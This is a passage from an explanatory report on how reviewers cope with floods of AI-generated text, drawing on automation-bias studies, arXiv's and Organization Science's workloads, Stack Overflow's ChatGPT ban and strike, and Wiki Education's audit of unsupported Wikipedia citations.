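Beck and colleagues mention content moderators who evaluate hate speech detected by AI as an example of people who work with automated suggestions, but did not study them. The workers they did study had a similar choice, to accept or reject a suggestion, and flagged fewer suggestions when they had to type a correction. Moderators may likewise overturn fewer removals if they can confirm one with a click but have to write an explanation to overturn it. They might then leave more posts wrongly removed, but also restore fewer posts that should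 have stayed down.

The experiment with radiologists, in which wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced, provides some evidence about professionals in a similar position. Moderators face a different problem, though, because they can disagree about whether a post is abusive even after reading it carefully, whereas a later test may establish whether a patient has cancer. When the rules are vague, a moderator has less independent evidence to challenge the system, and researchers find it harder to decide which recommendations were wrong.

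Moderators also see far more than ten items. Over months of work they may learn which kinds of posts the system misjudges, particularly if they hear about successful appeals. They may also become complacent if the system is nearly always right. Beck and colleagues warn that their task may have been too short to reveal fatigue or changes in behaviour over time.

A site cannot measure automation bias by counting how often its moderators agree with the AI. If they confirm 95% of its recommendations, the system may be right 95% of the time, or the moderators may be approving whatever it recommends. Asking a second moderator does not show which is true if both have seen the recommendation, because it can lead them to the same mistake. Beck and colleagues make the same point about studies that measure the quality of AI-assisted labelling by how often people agree.

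A better test would show the same posts to some moderators with the AI's recommendation and to others without it, and include some recommendations that experts have judged wrong. If moderators who saw a wrong recommendation made the same mistake more often than moderators who saw no recommendation, the difference would measure how much the system misled them. The site would need to make the same comparison for correct recommendations, because a system that occasionally misleads moderators may still prevent more errors than it causes, as the aid did in the simulated cockpit.

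## What does a growing backlog do to error-catching?

When submissions arrive faster than reviewers can check them, a backlog forms. Reviewers can then spend less time on each item, let the queue grow, or refuse some items unread. More organisations now face this choice because language models have reduced the work of writing text far more than the work of checking it.

### Why checking lags behind writing

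In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan collects evidence on 50 kinds of submission, from grant proposals to insurance claims, that language models have made almost effortless to produce. In one example, from a sales magazine, a Californian cybersecurity firm cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

Reviewing has not sped up as much as writing has. Kabir and colleagues spent about 25 minutes labelling each ChatGPT reply to a programming question, while ChatGPT could write one in seconds. Software can do some of the checking. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, suggests in an article republished by ScienceAlert that AI systems could check whether each reference in a paper exists and pass the doubtful ones to a person. But finding out whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for takes longer, as Lebleu's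 search through the register of Breton nobility showed.

The effort of writing also used to limit what reviewers received. An author who needed months to write a paper had good reason to submit only work that had a chance of being accepted. The same limit applied at arXiv, a site where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, that nobody could produce independent papers beyond a certain rate, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted well above that rate.

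Job applications provide the best measurement of what happens when that effort disappears. Narayanan describes a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI got more callbacks, but the correlation between a letter's fit to the job and callbacks fell by 51%. Employers stopped trusting the letters, which were no longer very informative, and relied more on work history. They may have adjusted because an employer soon finds out whether a new hire can do the work, which is feedback that moderators rarely get.

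### An invented example

Suppose a team of reviewers has 2,400 minutes a week. It can spend 12 minutes on each submission if it receives 200, but only three if it receives 800. Suppose also that 20% of the submissions contain an error, and that reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones when they spend 12 minutes on each, but only 45% when they spend three. All these figures are invented, including the fall in the catch rate.

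| | 200 submissions, 12 minutes each | 800 submissions, 3 minutes each | 800 submissions, 12 minutes for each one reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Faulty submissions reviewed | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Caught | 32 | 72 | 32 |
| Missed | 8 | 88 | 8 |
| Left unreviewed | 0 | 0 | 600, about 120 of them faulty |

If the team reviews everything, missed errors rise from 8 to 88 a week. With more submissions, the team would miss 32 errors even if it still caught 80% of them. The other 56 come from the shorter reviews.

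If the team keeps to 12 minutes per submission, it still misses only eight errors a week, but the backlog grows by 600 submissions a week. After ten weeks, 6,000 submissions are waiting, and the team would need 30 weeks to review them even if no more arrived. The organisation would need four teams of this size to give all 800 weekly submissions 12 minutes each.

Which policy lets fewer errors through depends on what happens to unreviewed work. A journal doesn't publish a paper until someone has reviewed it, so readers never see the 120 faulty submissions in the queue. On a site that publishes first and reviews later, readers see those 120 errors plus the eight that reviewers missed, for a total of 128, compared with 88 if the team reviews everything quickly. The hurried team also catches more errors, 72 instead of 32, because three minutes is enough to find the easier ones.

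The team could also turn away the submissions it has no time to review. If it picked 600 at random each week, it would reject about 480 sound ones. Skimming all 800 first would help it choose better, but at one minute each, that would take a third of the team's time and leave enough for only 133 full reviews.

Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, discusses the practice of editors rejecting papers without sending them to referees. He estimates that a good paper is 100 times as useful as a so-so one, yet ten so-so papers help a researcher's career more than one good one. If he is right, a journal loses little by rejecting many so-so papers but a great deal by rejecting a good one, so the case for desk rejection depends on how well editors can recognise good work at a glance.

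### Haste and fatigue

The 45% catch rate is only an assumption, but people do catch fewer errors when they hurry. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge news headlines twice, first within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then with no time limit. On the second attempt, participants believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones, so the extra time helped them tell true from false instead of just making them more suspicious.

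In Beck and colleagues' experiment, slower workers also caught more errors, but they rejected more correct values too, and they had chosen their own pace. Neither experiment shows how many more errors a reviewer misses when review time falls from 12 minutes to three. The effect probably depends on the type of error. A reviewer can spot a placeholder name in a list of references within three minutes, but may not find a cited book in that time.

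Long queues also mean long shifts. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They noticed fewer jumps after the first half hour. Reading articles is much less monotonous than watching a pointer, so reviewers may stay alert for longer, but none of the experiments with language-model text followed people through a full day's work.

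### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of these misses were accidental responses. After hundreds of images without a tool, participants answered "absent" almost automatically and sometimes realised their mistake just too late. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Later that year, Wolfe and colleagues let participants do the same with more realistic images of luggage, and the effect remained. Participants also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. They could still tell the images apart about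 as well (d′ was about the same), but they needed stronger evidence before they reported a target.

It can be reasonable to require stronger evidence before flagging an item when errors are rare. Consider a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. If p is the share of items that are wrong, this reviewer should flag an item only when the evidence favours an error by more than (1 − p)/p to one. When half the items are wrong, any evidence that favours an error is enough, and the reviewer misses about 11% of the errors. When 1% are wrong, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely to come from a wrong item as from a sound one. The reviewer then misses about 72% of the errors but flags only about one sound item in a thousand.

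The policy works badly when a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they saw the same mammograms in a session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The effect persisted despite the radiologists' years of training.

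### Could better models make errors easier to miss?

Results on visual search suggest that reviewers would miss a larger share of mistakes if models made fewer of them. This is an inference from experiments that used images, and a false sentence has no distinctive shape to look for. The main experiments with language-model text do not test it, because wrong answers were too common in them.

The errors that remain may also be harder to find. If a developer fixes the simple mistakes first, more of the remaining ones will require understanding to catch, and workers in Beck and colleagues' study usually missed that kind. Reviewers may become more complacent as a model improves.

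Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose 20% of 1,000 texts are wrong and reviewers miss a fifth of the faulty ones, so 40 get through. If a better model cuts the share of wrong texts to 2% and reviewers miss half of those, only ten get through. But if people use the better model to submit four times as many texts, the number that get through rises back to 40.

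A backlog can also raise error prevalence instead of lowering it. If easier writing mainly attracts careless authors, the share of faulty submissions will rise even as the models improve, and reviewers will see errors all the time. They might then become more suspicious and reject more sound work. Which effect is stronger probably varies by organisation.

### More papers at *Organization Science*

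ChatGPT answers overwhelmed Stack Overflow's volunteers soon after the chatbot's release in late 2022, but the strain on research journals grew more gradually. The most detailed figures come from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, whose AI task force examined 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. In *More Versus Better* (2026), the task force concludes that language models, combined with the pressure to publish, are producing more research but not better research.

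Submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* attributes the increase mainly to AI-generated text, which the task force found lower in quality than human writing. The 42% is a count of papers, but the attribution depends on Pangram, a detector that scores each text from zero to one and which Wiki Education also uses. According to Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review*, the task force warns that no detector is fully reliable for a single text and applies its findings only to the papers as a whole.

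Heavily AI-written papers did badly. After ChatGPT's launch, editors gave a "revise and resubmit" decision to 11.9% of papers with scores of up to 15%, but to 3.2% of papers with scores of 70% or more. This does not show that using a model made a paper worse. Researchers with weaker projects may have relied on models more, or editors may have disliked prose they recognised as machine-written.

The increase comes from publishing incentives as well as technology. Business schools often judge their staff by publications in 24 journals listed by the University of Texas at Dallas. Schools that had responded most strongly to the list in the past also increased their submissions after ChatGPT's release, and most of the extra papers had AI scores above 15%.

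These papers were not especially fluent. Papers with higher AI scores tended to score lower on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length (the correlation was −0.4). They also contained more jargon and less hedging. If editors overlooked errors in them, ease of reading is an unlikely reason, though their confident tone or density might have contributed. Cohen notes that much of the text probably came from older models, which wrote clumsier prose than newer ones.

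The journal responded by going from six deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Both groups grew faster than submissions, so if the figures cover comparable periods, the number of new papers per editor fell by roughly a quarter. Even so, some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The journal avoided a larger workload per editor only because more academics gave their time, and a volunteer site may not find as many.

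Referees have begun to use models as well. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now show signs of AI use, compared with almost none before ChatGPT. These reviews discuss theory more and data less. Editors' decisions tended to agree with human reviews but showed no such tendency with heavily AI-written ones. A referee who says little about the data is less likely to report an error in it, so the extra reviews may add less protection than expected from their number. The task force did not test whether overwork had led referees to use models.

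None of these figures measures how many errors reviewers miss. According to the detector, published articles are still overwhelmingly human-written, and Cohen presents this as evidence that editors are stopping most of the weak work. But the detector doesn't check whether those articles are accurate. To learn whether the journal now misses more errors, someone would have to recheck accepted papers from before and after the increase.

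### arXiv limits what people can submit

arXiv has fewer defences than a journal. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees who decide whether a paper is a suitable piece of scholarship and belongs in the category its author chose. They do not referee it. Data & Society, a research institute, reports that moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day, but now receive polished papers full of citations that can turn out to be meaningless on a closer reading. This is testimony from one person it interviewed, not a measurement, but it describes a problem that a moderator cannot solve without spending more time on each paper.

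Boboris reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. Data & Society puts the September 2025 figure at 26,000, so annual growth rose from about 26% to about 55%. The September 2026 submissions also created work beyond moderation, generating almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five submissions.

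arXiv has introduced a series of limits over the past year. In October 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review at a journal or conference, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025). A review article summarises existing research and a position paper argues for a view, so neither needs new results. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. Moderators previously decided whether to accept such papers. The change saves them time by leaving the checking to referees, whose own queues are also growing.

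In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. An endorser can vouch that someone is a genuine researcher, but such researchers also submit text they haven't checked.

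On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. He gave the example of fabricated references, like those that had passed review at NeurIPS. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, he also cited leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a summary or a reminder to fill in the real numbers from the experiments.

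A moderator can recognise a leftover chatbot remark in a moment without understanding the paper. Dietterich argued that if authors overlooked it, nobody can trust the rest of the paper either, so the moderator doesn't have to find out which other claims are wrong. The rule lets moderators reject a paper without checking its claims, but it only catches the most careless authors. Someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and looks up the references can still submit a paper with a confidently stated error in its argument.

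CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv sees the ban as a way to enforce its existing rules. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, said rejection rates had climbed and the number of papers held for closer review had climbed faster. Banned authors can ask to return after a year. Dietterich said they would then have to get their papers through peer review before posting them. Sigurðsson described a more flexible system, in which arXiv requires this in some cases and usually lifts the condition after three papers.

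Kovanovic objected to banning every author of a paper for one person's mistake, because members of large teams divide the work and trust one another to do their part. Sigurðsson said arXiv would not suspend thousands of people over one submission from a large collaboration, but would ask the collaboration to identify who posted it. Smaller teams don't get this exception, so their members have a reason to check one another's references before they submit.

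On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, adds that rejected papers also count towards the limit, because they take up moderators' time, and that a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. A group could therefore post more papers by taking turns to upload them.

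The cap makes sense if a few people create much of the work. Dietterich said they do, and Boboris reports a sharp rise in the number of papers each author submits. But the cap applies to good and bad papers alike, so a researcher with three sound papers has to wait, while someone who submits two careless ones a month is unaffected. It also cannot do much about growth from new authors. According to The Insider, the artificial intelligence category has grown more than sixfold in two years, and some of that must reflect wider interest in the subject.

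Like the journal's figures, arXiv's numbers measure workload. Its moderators may be rejecting a larger share of papers because more are bad or because the moderators have become stricter. Neither the rejection rate nor the number of support tickets shows how many faulty papers they accept.

### False and accurate error reports

The same problem affects people who check reports of errors. The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay anyone who found a security flaw in it. Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) reports that the project suspended these payments from 1 February 2026. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, had published examples of long, alarming reports written by language models. Each seemed to describe a serious vulnerability, but a developer who knew the code found none. The senders often disputed the verdict,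 which took up more time.

The false statement in these reports is that a flaw exists. Believing it wastes a developer's time on an unnecessary repair, while wrongly dismissing a genuine report leaves a flaw for attackers to use. According to Hackaday, some reports still described genuine flaws, but these had become hard to find among the false ones. The research on rare targets suggests that developers would then dismiss more of the genuine reports, though Hackaday gives no figures to confirm this. Ending the payments removes one motive for sending speculative reports, but it may also discourage skilled people who spend days looking for a real flaw. The reports that still arrive are no quicker to check.

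Accurate error reports can overwhelm a checker too. For more than half a century, Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report mistakes in his books, and he pays at least $2.56 to the first person to report each one. In November 2026 he announced on his Stanford University page that he could not keep up with reports that readers had prepared with the help of AI. According to CafeF's *AI khiến huyền thoại lập trình phải kêu cứu*, a Vietnamese news report, he will not look at any report sent after 25 November until he has updated the list of known errors for that book.

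When Knuth spot-checked recent reports, he found that other readers had already sent him most of the errors. Kiến Thức's *AI khiến Donald Knuth quá tải* notes that the number of new errors therefore did not grow as much as the number of reports. A mistake that several people report independently is probably real, although people who use similar models could also report the same false alarm. These accounts all rely on Knuth's own announcement and do not give the number of reports or how many were wrong.

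Even a correct report takes up Knuth's time, because he checks each one himself. The delay may also lead to more duplicate reports. Readers can compare their findings with his published list, but the list doesn't include errors still waiting in the queue. Until he adds them, other readers with the same tools can find the same mistakes and reasonably believe they are the first to do so.

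## What happened at Stack Overflow and Wikipedia?

Volunteers review most of what people post on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, and both communities have banned most machine-written text. Stack Overflow's moderators announced their ban in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. English Wikipedia's editors added rules one at a time and adopted a broad ban in March 2026. Both groups debate their rules in public, so it is easy to find out why reviewers felt overwhelmed, but much harder to find out how many errors they missed.

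### Why Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. A company owns the sites, but volunteers moderate the content. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) explains that users earn reputation points for good questions and answers, and with enough points they can edit, close or delete other people's posts. Each community also elects a small number of moderators, who have wider powers and handle the difficult cases.

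After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow moderators noticed a sudden increase in poor answers. According to Candid.Technology's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT*, they called the chatbot's answers "substantially harmful to the site" and to people looking for help, because too few were correct. The wrong answers usually looked right, and anyone could produce them with almost no effort. Thousands of these posts swamped the volunteers, who often had to read an answer closely and know something about the subject to tell that it was wrong.

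People had always posted wrong answers on Stack Overflow, and other users had voted them down. This works if wrong answers look wrong, or if there are few enough answers for someone with the right knowledge to check each one. ChatGPT's answers looked plausible, and there were too many to check.

Under the ban, moderators had to decide only whether a machine had written an answer, not whether the answer was correct. This was easier because checking an answer properly can take many minutes, whereas a moderator who has seen hundreds of ChatGPT's answers might recognise the style in seconds. On Stack Exchange's policy forum, a moderator of Super User, a sister site for computer users, admitted not knowing whether a few suspected AI answers were correct. The ban allowed moderators to remove such answers anyway.

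Removing answers because a machine wrote them saves time, but it also removes correct answers and leaves wrong human ones in place. The number of removed posts therefore doesn't measure how many errors moderators caught. The moderators relied on their own experience when they claimed that too few of ChatGPT's answers were correct, though Kabir and colleagues later found incorrect information in about half of the answers they examined.

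*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban's effects, compared Stack Overflow with a forum on Reddit. It reports that answers on Stack Overflow received more upvotes after the ban, which suggests that users thought the answers were better. Users also posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

Upvotes are a poor measure of accuracy because voters, like moderators, can miss a confident error. Each answer might also have received more votes without being any better if the same number of voters had fewer answers to choose from. In an experiment with 440 participants in the same study, contributors made more effort to signal their knowledge when a site restricted AI text. Some of the extra votes may have rewarded those signals instead of better information.

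The fall in activity is also difficult to interpret. Wu and colleagues cite research that attributes a decline in posts, especially by new users, to the arrival of chatbots. Programmers who could get an answer from ChatGPT had less reason to ask other people, regardless of Stack Overflow's rules. The comparison with Reddit helps separate the effect of chatbots from that of the ban, but only if chatbots would have affected both sites equally without the ban.

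### The 2023 strike

On 29 May 2023, the company privately asked moderators to stop flagging AI content. The next day it published a policy that conflicted with the private one, according to the timeline by Wu and colleagues. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that the company justified the change by arguing that moderators' intuition was inadequate and that AI text detectors were inaccurate.

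The company was worried about false alarms, in which a moderator wrongly concludes that a machine wrote an answer and could delete an honest person's work and suspend their account. The moderators, who were worried about misses, complained in an open letter on 5 June, quoted by DevClass, that they could no longer remove AI answers "outside of exceedingly narrow circumstances". They warned that such content would eventually make the sites worthless, and announced that they would stop moderating.

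In response to the company's point about detectors, a Stack Overflow moderator said that moderators there had not relied on them as a primary factor, and that most or all had not used them at all. This did not answer the point about intuition, because a person can also mistake a careful human writer for a machine.

Stack Exchange published figures in June to support its position. It acknowledged that they did not come from formal studies but considered them good enough for making decisions. The company argued that the rate at which people posted ChatGPT answers had fallen.

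Neither side had the data to settle the dispute. Moderators knew how many posts they had removed, but neither they nor the company knew how many of those a machine had written. Nobody could therefore calculate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

The strike showed how much work the volunteers had been doing. Moderation queues and spam built up quickly, particularly on Stack Overflow. SmokeDetector, a volunteer-run spam-detection system, was offline during the strike, and a Stack Exchange user remarked that spam had become noticeable without it. But spam is usually easy to recognise, so we can't infer much from its return about how many plausible wrong answers the moderators normally caught.

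AI was only part of the reason for the strike. Wu and colleagues studied 2,070 messages from the policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many described years of declining trust in the company. They often mentioned its 2019 decision to remove a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015.

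The researchers contacted 195 people to find those 14, so the interviews may overrepresent people with strong feelings about the dispute. Still, the public messages are consistent with the interviews. Moderators insisted that they were protesting against a company that changed the rules without consulting them, not against AI in general. The strike is therefore better evidence of a breakdown in trust than of how badly AI answers had damaged the site.

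### What the settlement changed

Representatives of the strikers and the company announced an agreement on 2 August 2023. The company withdrew its policy, and Stack Exchange published an interim one a few days later. Moderators could now act on a suspected AI post if it showed one strong sign of machine writing or several weak ones. They did not have to record the signs each time, but had to be able to explain a decision if company staff asked.

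The moderators asked the company to keep the list of signs secret so that people could not learn to avoid them. One user suggested that some signs were too obvious to need hiding, such as an opening line stating that a language model wrote the answer. Another noted that the list would have to be revised regularly because newer models leave different traces.

One participant questioned the need for the new standard, asking why moderators could use their own judgment on spam and vote fraud but needed an approved list for AI text. The participant had seen no convincing evidence that moderators wrongly suspended more people over AI than over anything else. The company had not proved that they did, but text suspected of being AI-written is harder to judge than most spam. Moderators can tell from the content alone that an advertisement for sunglasses under a programming question breaks the rules,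 but an ordinary paragraph about a Python function breaks them only if a machine wrote it.

A moderator of Super User said the work was much the same as before the dispute, apart from the length of suspensions. But one of the strikers' negotiators warned users that moderators might take a long time to handle new flags because so many were already waiting.

In the agreement, the company also promised to warn users when they pasted text into the answer box, in case they did not know about the ban. It then tested a banner on Stack Overflow that reminded users of the rule. Stack Exchange (2024) reported that users who saw the banner had fewer posts flagged as AI-generated, while the rate of answering did not change significantly.

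Some users may have written their own answers after seeing the banner, or AI answers may have been too small a share of the total for their loss to show. Some users may also have disguised AI answers so that nobody flagged them. The published summary does not distinguish between these possibilities or compare the accuracy of the answers.

The ban was originally described as temporary, but DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that it was still in force when the network began to experiment with its own AI answers. The experiment started on three smaller sites, about arts and crafts, the Raspberry Pi computer and user experience. An AI system drafts an answer, which stays hidden until users with at least 50 reputation points have checked and edited it. The site then publishes it under a bot's name.

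Under this arrangement, reviewers check model output instead of submissions. Reputation points show that other users valued a person's earlier posts, but not that the person knows enough to check a given answer. Readers might also be more likely to believe an approved error than an ordinary one, since the site presents it as verified. DevClass gives no figures on how often reviewers approved wrong answers.

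DevClass also reports a sharp fall in traffic to Stack Overflow, probably because programmers now get help from AI tools while they write code. Moderators have less to review when fewer people post, so a shorter review queue would not show that the ban had worked or that moderators had become better at catching errors.

### How Wikipedia's rules developed

In 2023, Wikipedia volunteers including Ilyas Lebleu, who later checked the citation about the La Bourdonnaye family, noticed articles whose style did not match the rest of the encyclopedia, Lebleu recalled in WUSF's *Wikipedia editors publish new guide* (2025). The volunteers found they could produce similar prose with ChatGPT. They then founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair such articles, and used the chatbot's typical phrases to help identify them, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*.

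Searching for these phrases finds text by people who copied a chatbot's output without much editing. It is much less likely to find an unsupported sentence in a plain style, such as the one about Trégomar. The articles the project found therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of all AI-written articles contained errors.

In August 2025 Wikipedia editors extended "speedy deletion" to articles that were obviously machine-generated with minimal human input, according to The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* (2025). Speedy deletion lets an administrator delete a page without the discussion that editors usually hold, which lasts about a week.

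Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* records complaints made during the debate over this rule. One reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and others described articles full of false statements and fake references that took a long time to fix. These complaints are good evidence that reviewers felt overworked, but they concern drafts the reviewers had evidently recognised as bad, so they don't show how many convincing drafts the same reviewers accepted.

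The rule, like arXiv's penalties for leftover chatbot remarks, saves time on careless submissions but does not catch convincing ones. Volunteers could use the saved time to check sources in less obvious cases, but nobody has reported whether they have.

In November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch", as quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. This left a large gap, because the guideline did not stop people from adding machine-written paragraphs to existing articles.

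On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough (Quartz, *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles*).

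The vote was 40 to 2, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part and that many had regarded the November guideline as a placeholder. The vote shows strong agreement among the experienced volunteers who joined the discussion, but it does not measure how often AI text contains errors.

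According to the guideline, the ban exists because machine-written text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. The ban lets editors object to a passage because a machine wrote it, even before they have found anything wrong with it. But the guideline warns that style alone does not justify sanctions against an editor, since some people write like a chatbot. If the author denies using one, a reviewer may still have to check the claims against the sources.

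The ban may reduce how much AI text people submit, but it does not make a convincing passage quicker to verify. The translation exception also lets unsupported citations carry over from the original article.

Wikipedia's editors don't know exactly how much machine-written text they receive. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% of new English Wikipedia articles are AI-generated, with lower quality and problems such as hallucinated references. The estimate measures how common AI text is, not how many errors reviewers missed.

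### Wiki Education's audit

Wiki Education came closer to measuring missed errors in 2025, when its staff rechecked articles already on Wikipedia. The organisation brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, many of them university students who write articles as coursework. In the first half of that year, staff noticed more signs of AI text in participants' work, such as bold type and bulleted lists in strange places, and wanted to know whether the content was accurate.

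Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran every new article that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, the detector the organisation still uses. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the articles it flagged.

| Result | Articles |
|---|---|
| New articles since 2022 | 3,078 |
| Flagged by Pangram | 178 (5.8% of new articles) |
| Flagged articles with fake sources | about 12 (7% of flagged articles) |
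| Flagged articles that failed verification | at least 119 (more than two-thirds of flagged articles) |

Most of the articles cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the claims, although the staff had expected to find many invented references. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

This is evidence that reviewers missed errors, not just that they had extra work. Since ChatGPT's release, staff had spot-checked new editors' contributions mainly to confirm that the cited sources existed. An article with real sources could pass that check even if none of them supported its claims. Instructors and other Wikipedia editors could also have opened the sources, but the unsupported claims remained until the audit.

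The audit still does not provide a miss rate, because staff did not count the faulty articles that reviewers had stopped earlier or audit the 2,900 articles that Pangram had left unflagged. Some of those 2,900 may also have contained unsupported claims, whether people or undetected language models wrote them.

Wiki Education gives only overall percentages for the flagged articles, which date from between ChatGPT's release and mid-2025, so the results also do not show that models had moved from inventing references to misciting real ones. Finding a trend would require separate figures for fake sources and failed verification in each term.

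Staff had to do more than correct citations. They moved recent articles back to sandboxes, where editors work on drafts. If a subject deserved an article but most of the text failed verification, they cut the article to a stub, a very short entry. They proposed deleting articles they considered beyond repair.

Other editors cancelled several of those deletions, even though Wiki Education's staff considered the content fully hallucinated. Wiki Education takes this as a sign that Wikipedia's editors disagree about AI. Some of the editors who cancelled the deletions may instead have thought that the subjects deserved articles and that someone could rewrite the text.

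### The missing comparison group

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected to Wiki Education's audit, pointing out that unsupported claims were a problem on Wikipedia long before ChatGPT. Staff had investigated only articles that Pangram flagged, so the commenter asked what the normal failure rate was.

The objection matters most for the two-thirds figure, which counts articles rather than sentences. If one unsupported sentence is enough for an article to fail, even a small rate of human error could make many long articles fail. For example, if human editors got 2% of their citations wrong (an invented figure) and these errors occurred independently, about 55% of articles with 40 citations would contain at least one error.

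Ordinary human error does not easily explain why nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. If human writers got 2% of citations wrong, almost no article would have more than a few bad ones. Even at 20%, most cited sentences would still pass. The audit is therefore good evidence that these articles were unusually unreliable, but it cannot show how much worse they were than other students' work.

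Wiki Education's mid-2026 update does not answer the objection. The organization states that a flag from Pangram correlates with a strong likelihood that text will fail verification, but it gives no failure rate for unflagged text. Staff could estimate that rate by checking some articles from before ChatGPT and some later ones that Pangram did not flag. The checkers should not know which group an article belongs to, because someone who expects a claim to be unsupported may search less patiently for the passage that supports it.

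### Fewer flags after new guidance

In the autumn term of 2025, Wiki Education began telling participants not to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia and checking their edits with Pangram in near real time. Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026) describes these as pivotal changes to the programme. When Pangram flagged an edit, the participant received an automatic email, and staff removed any flagged text that had reached a live article.

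Only 314 of the 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025 concerned live articles. Most came from practice exercises and drafts, so staff could speak to many participants before they published anything. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles if earlier trends continued. Pangram flagged 5% of participants for doing so.

The emails also led some instructors to check the work themselves. Many students insisted that they had written the flagged text. Wiki Education asked instructors to look for each fact in its cited source instead of arguing about who wrote the text, and many who tried this concluded that chatbots could not yet write verifiable Wikipedia text. Unlike many volunteers who screen unfamiliar drafts, these instructors knew the subject and had a specific reason to open the sources.

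By the mid-2026 update, the share of student contributions that Pangram flagged had fallen to just above 10%, from a peak in the spring term of 2025. The earlier 5% isn't comparable because it counted only participants with alerts in live articles. Wiki Education attributes the fall to its guidance and emails. The timing is consistent with this, since the share had been rising until the term when they began.

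Students may also have learned to avoid detection. They knew the organisation was checking their work, and some programs rewrite AI text to make it look human. Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. It also had no comparison group of classes without the new guidance, and the 25% was a projection from earlier terms. The drop in flags is encouraging, but unless the unflagged text is mostly sound, it doesn't show that fewer unsupported claims reached Wikipedia.

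In the same update, Wiki Education announced a new exercise in which students will choose an article to which an earlier participant added flagged text, read a cited source and try to find the claim there. If the organisation recorded the results and included some articles that Pangram had never flagged, the exercise could begin to provide the comparison that the original audit lacked.

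## Does spotting machine-written text solve the problem?

A reviewer without time to check whether a text is true may instead ask whether a machine wrote it. Judging style doesn't require looking up sources or knowing the subject, and software can do it cheaply. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) put the cost at $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to judge 1,000 documents of about 750 words each.

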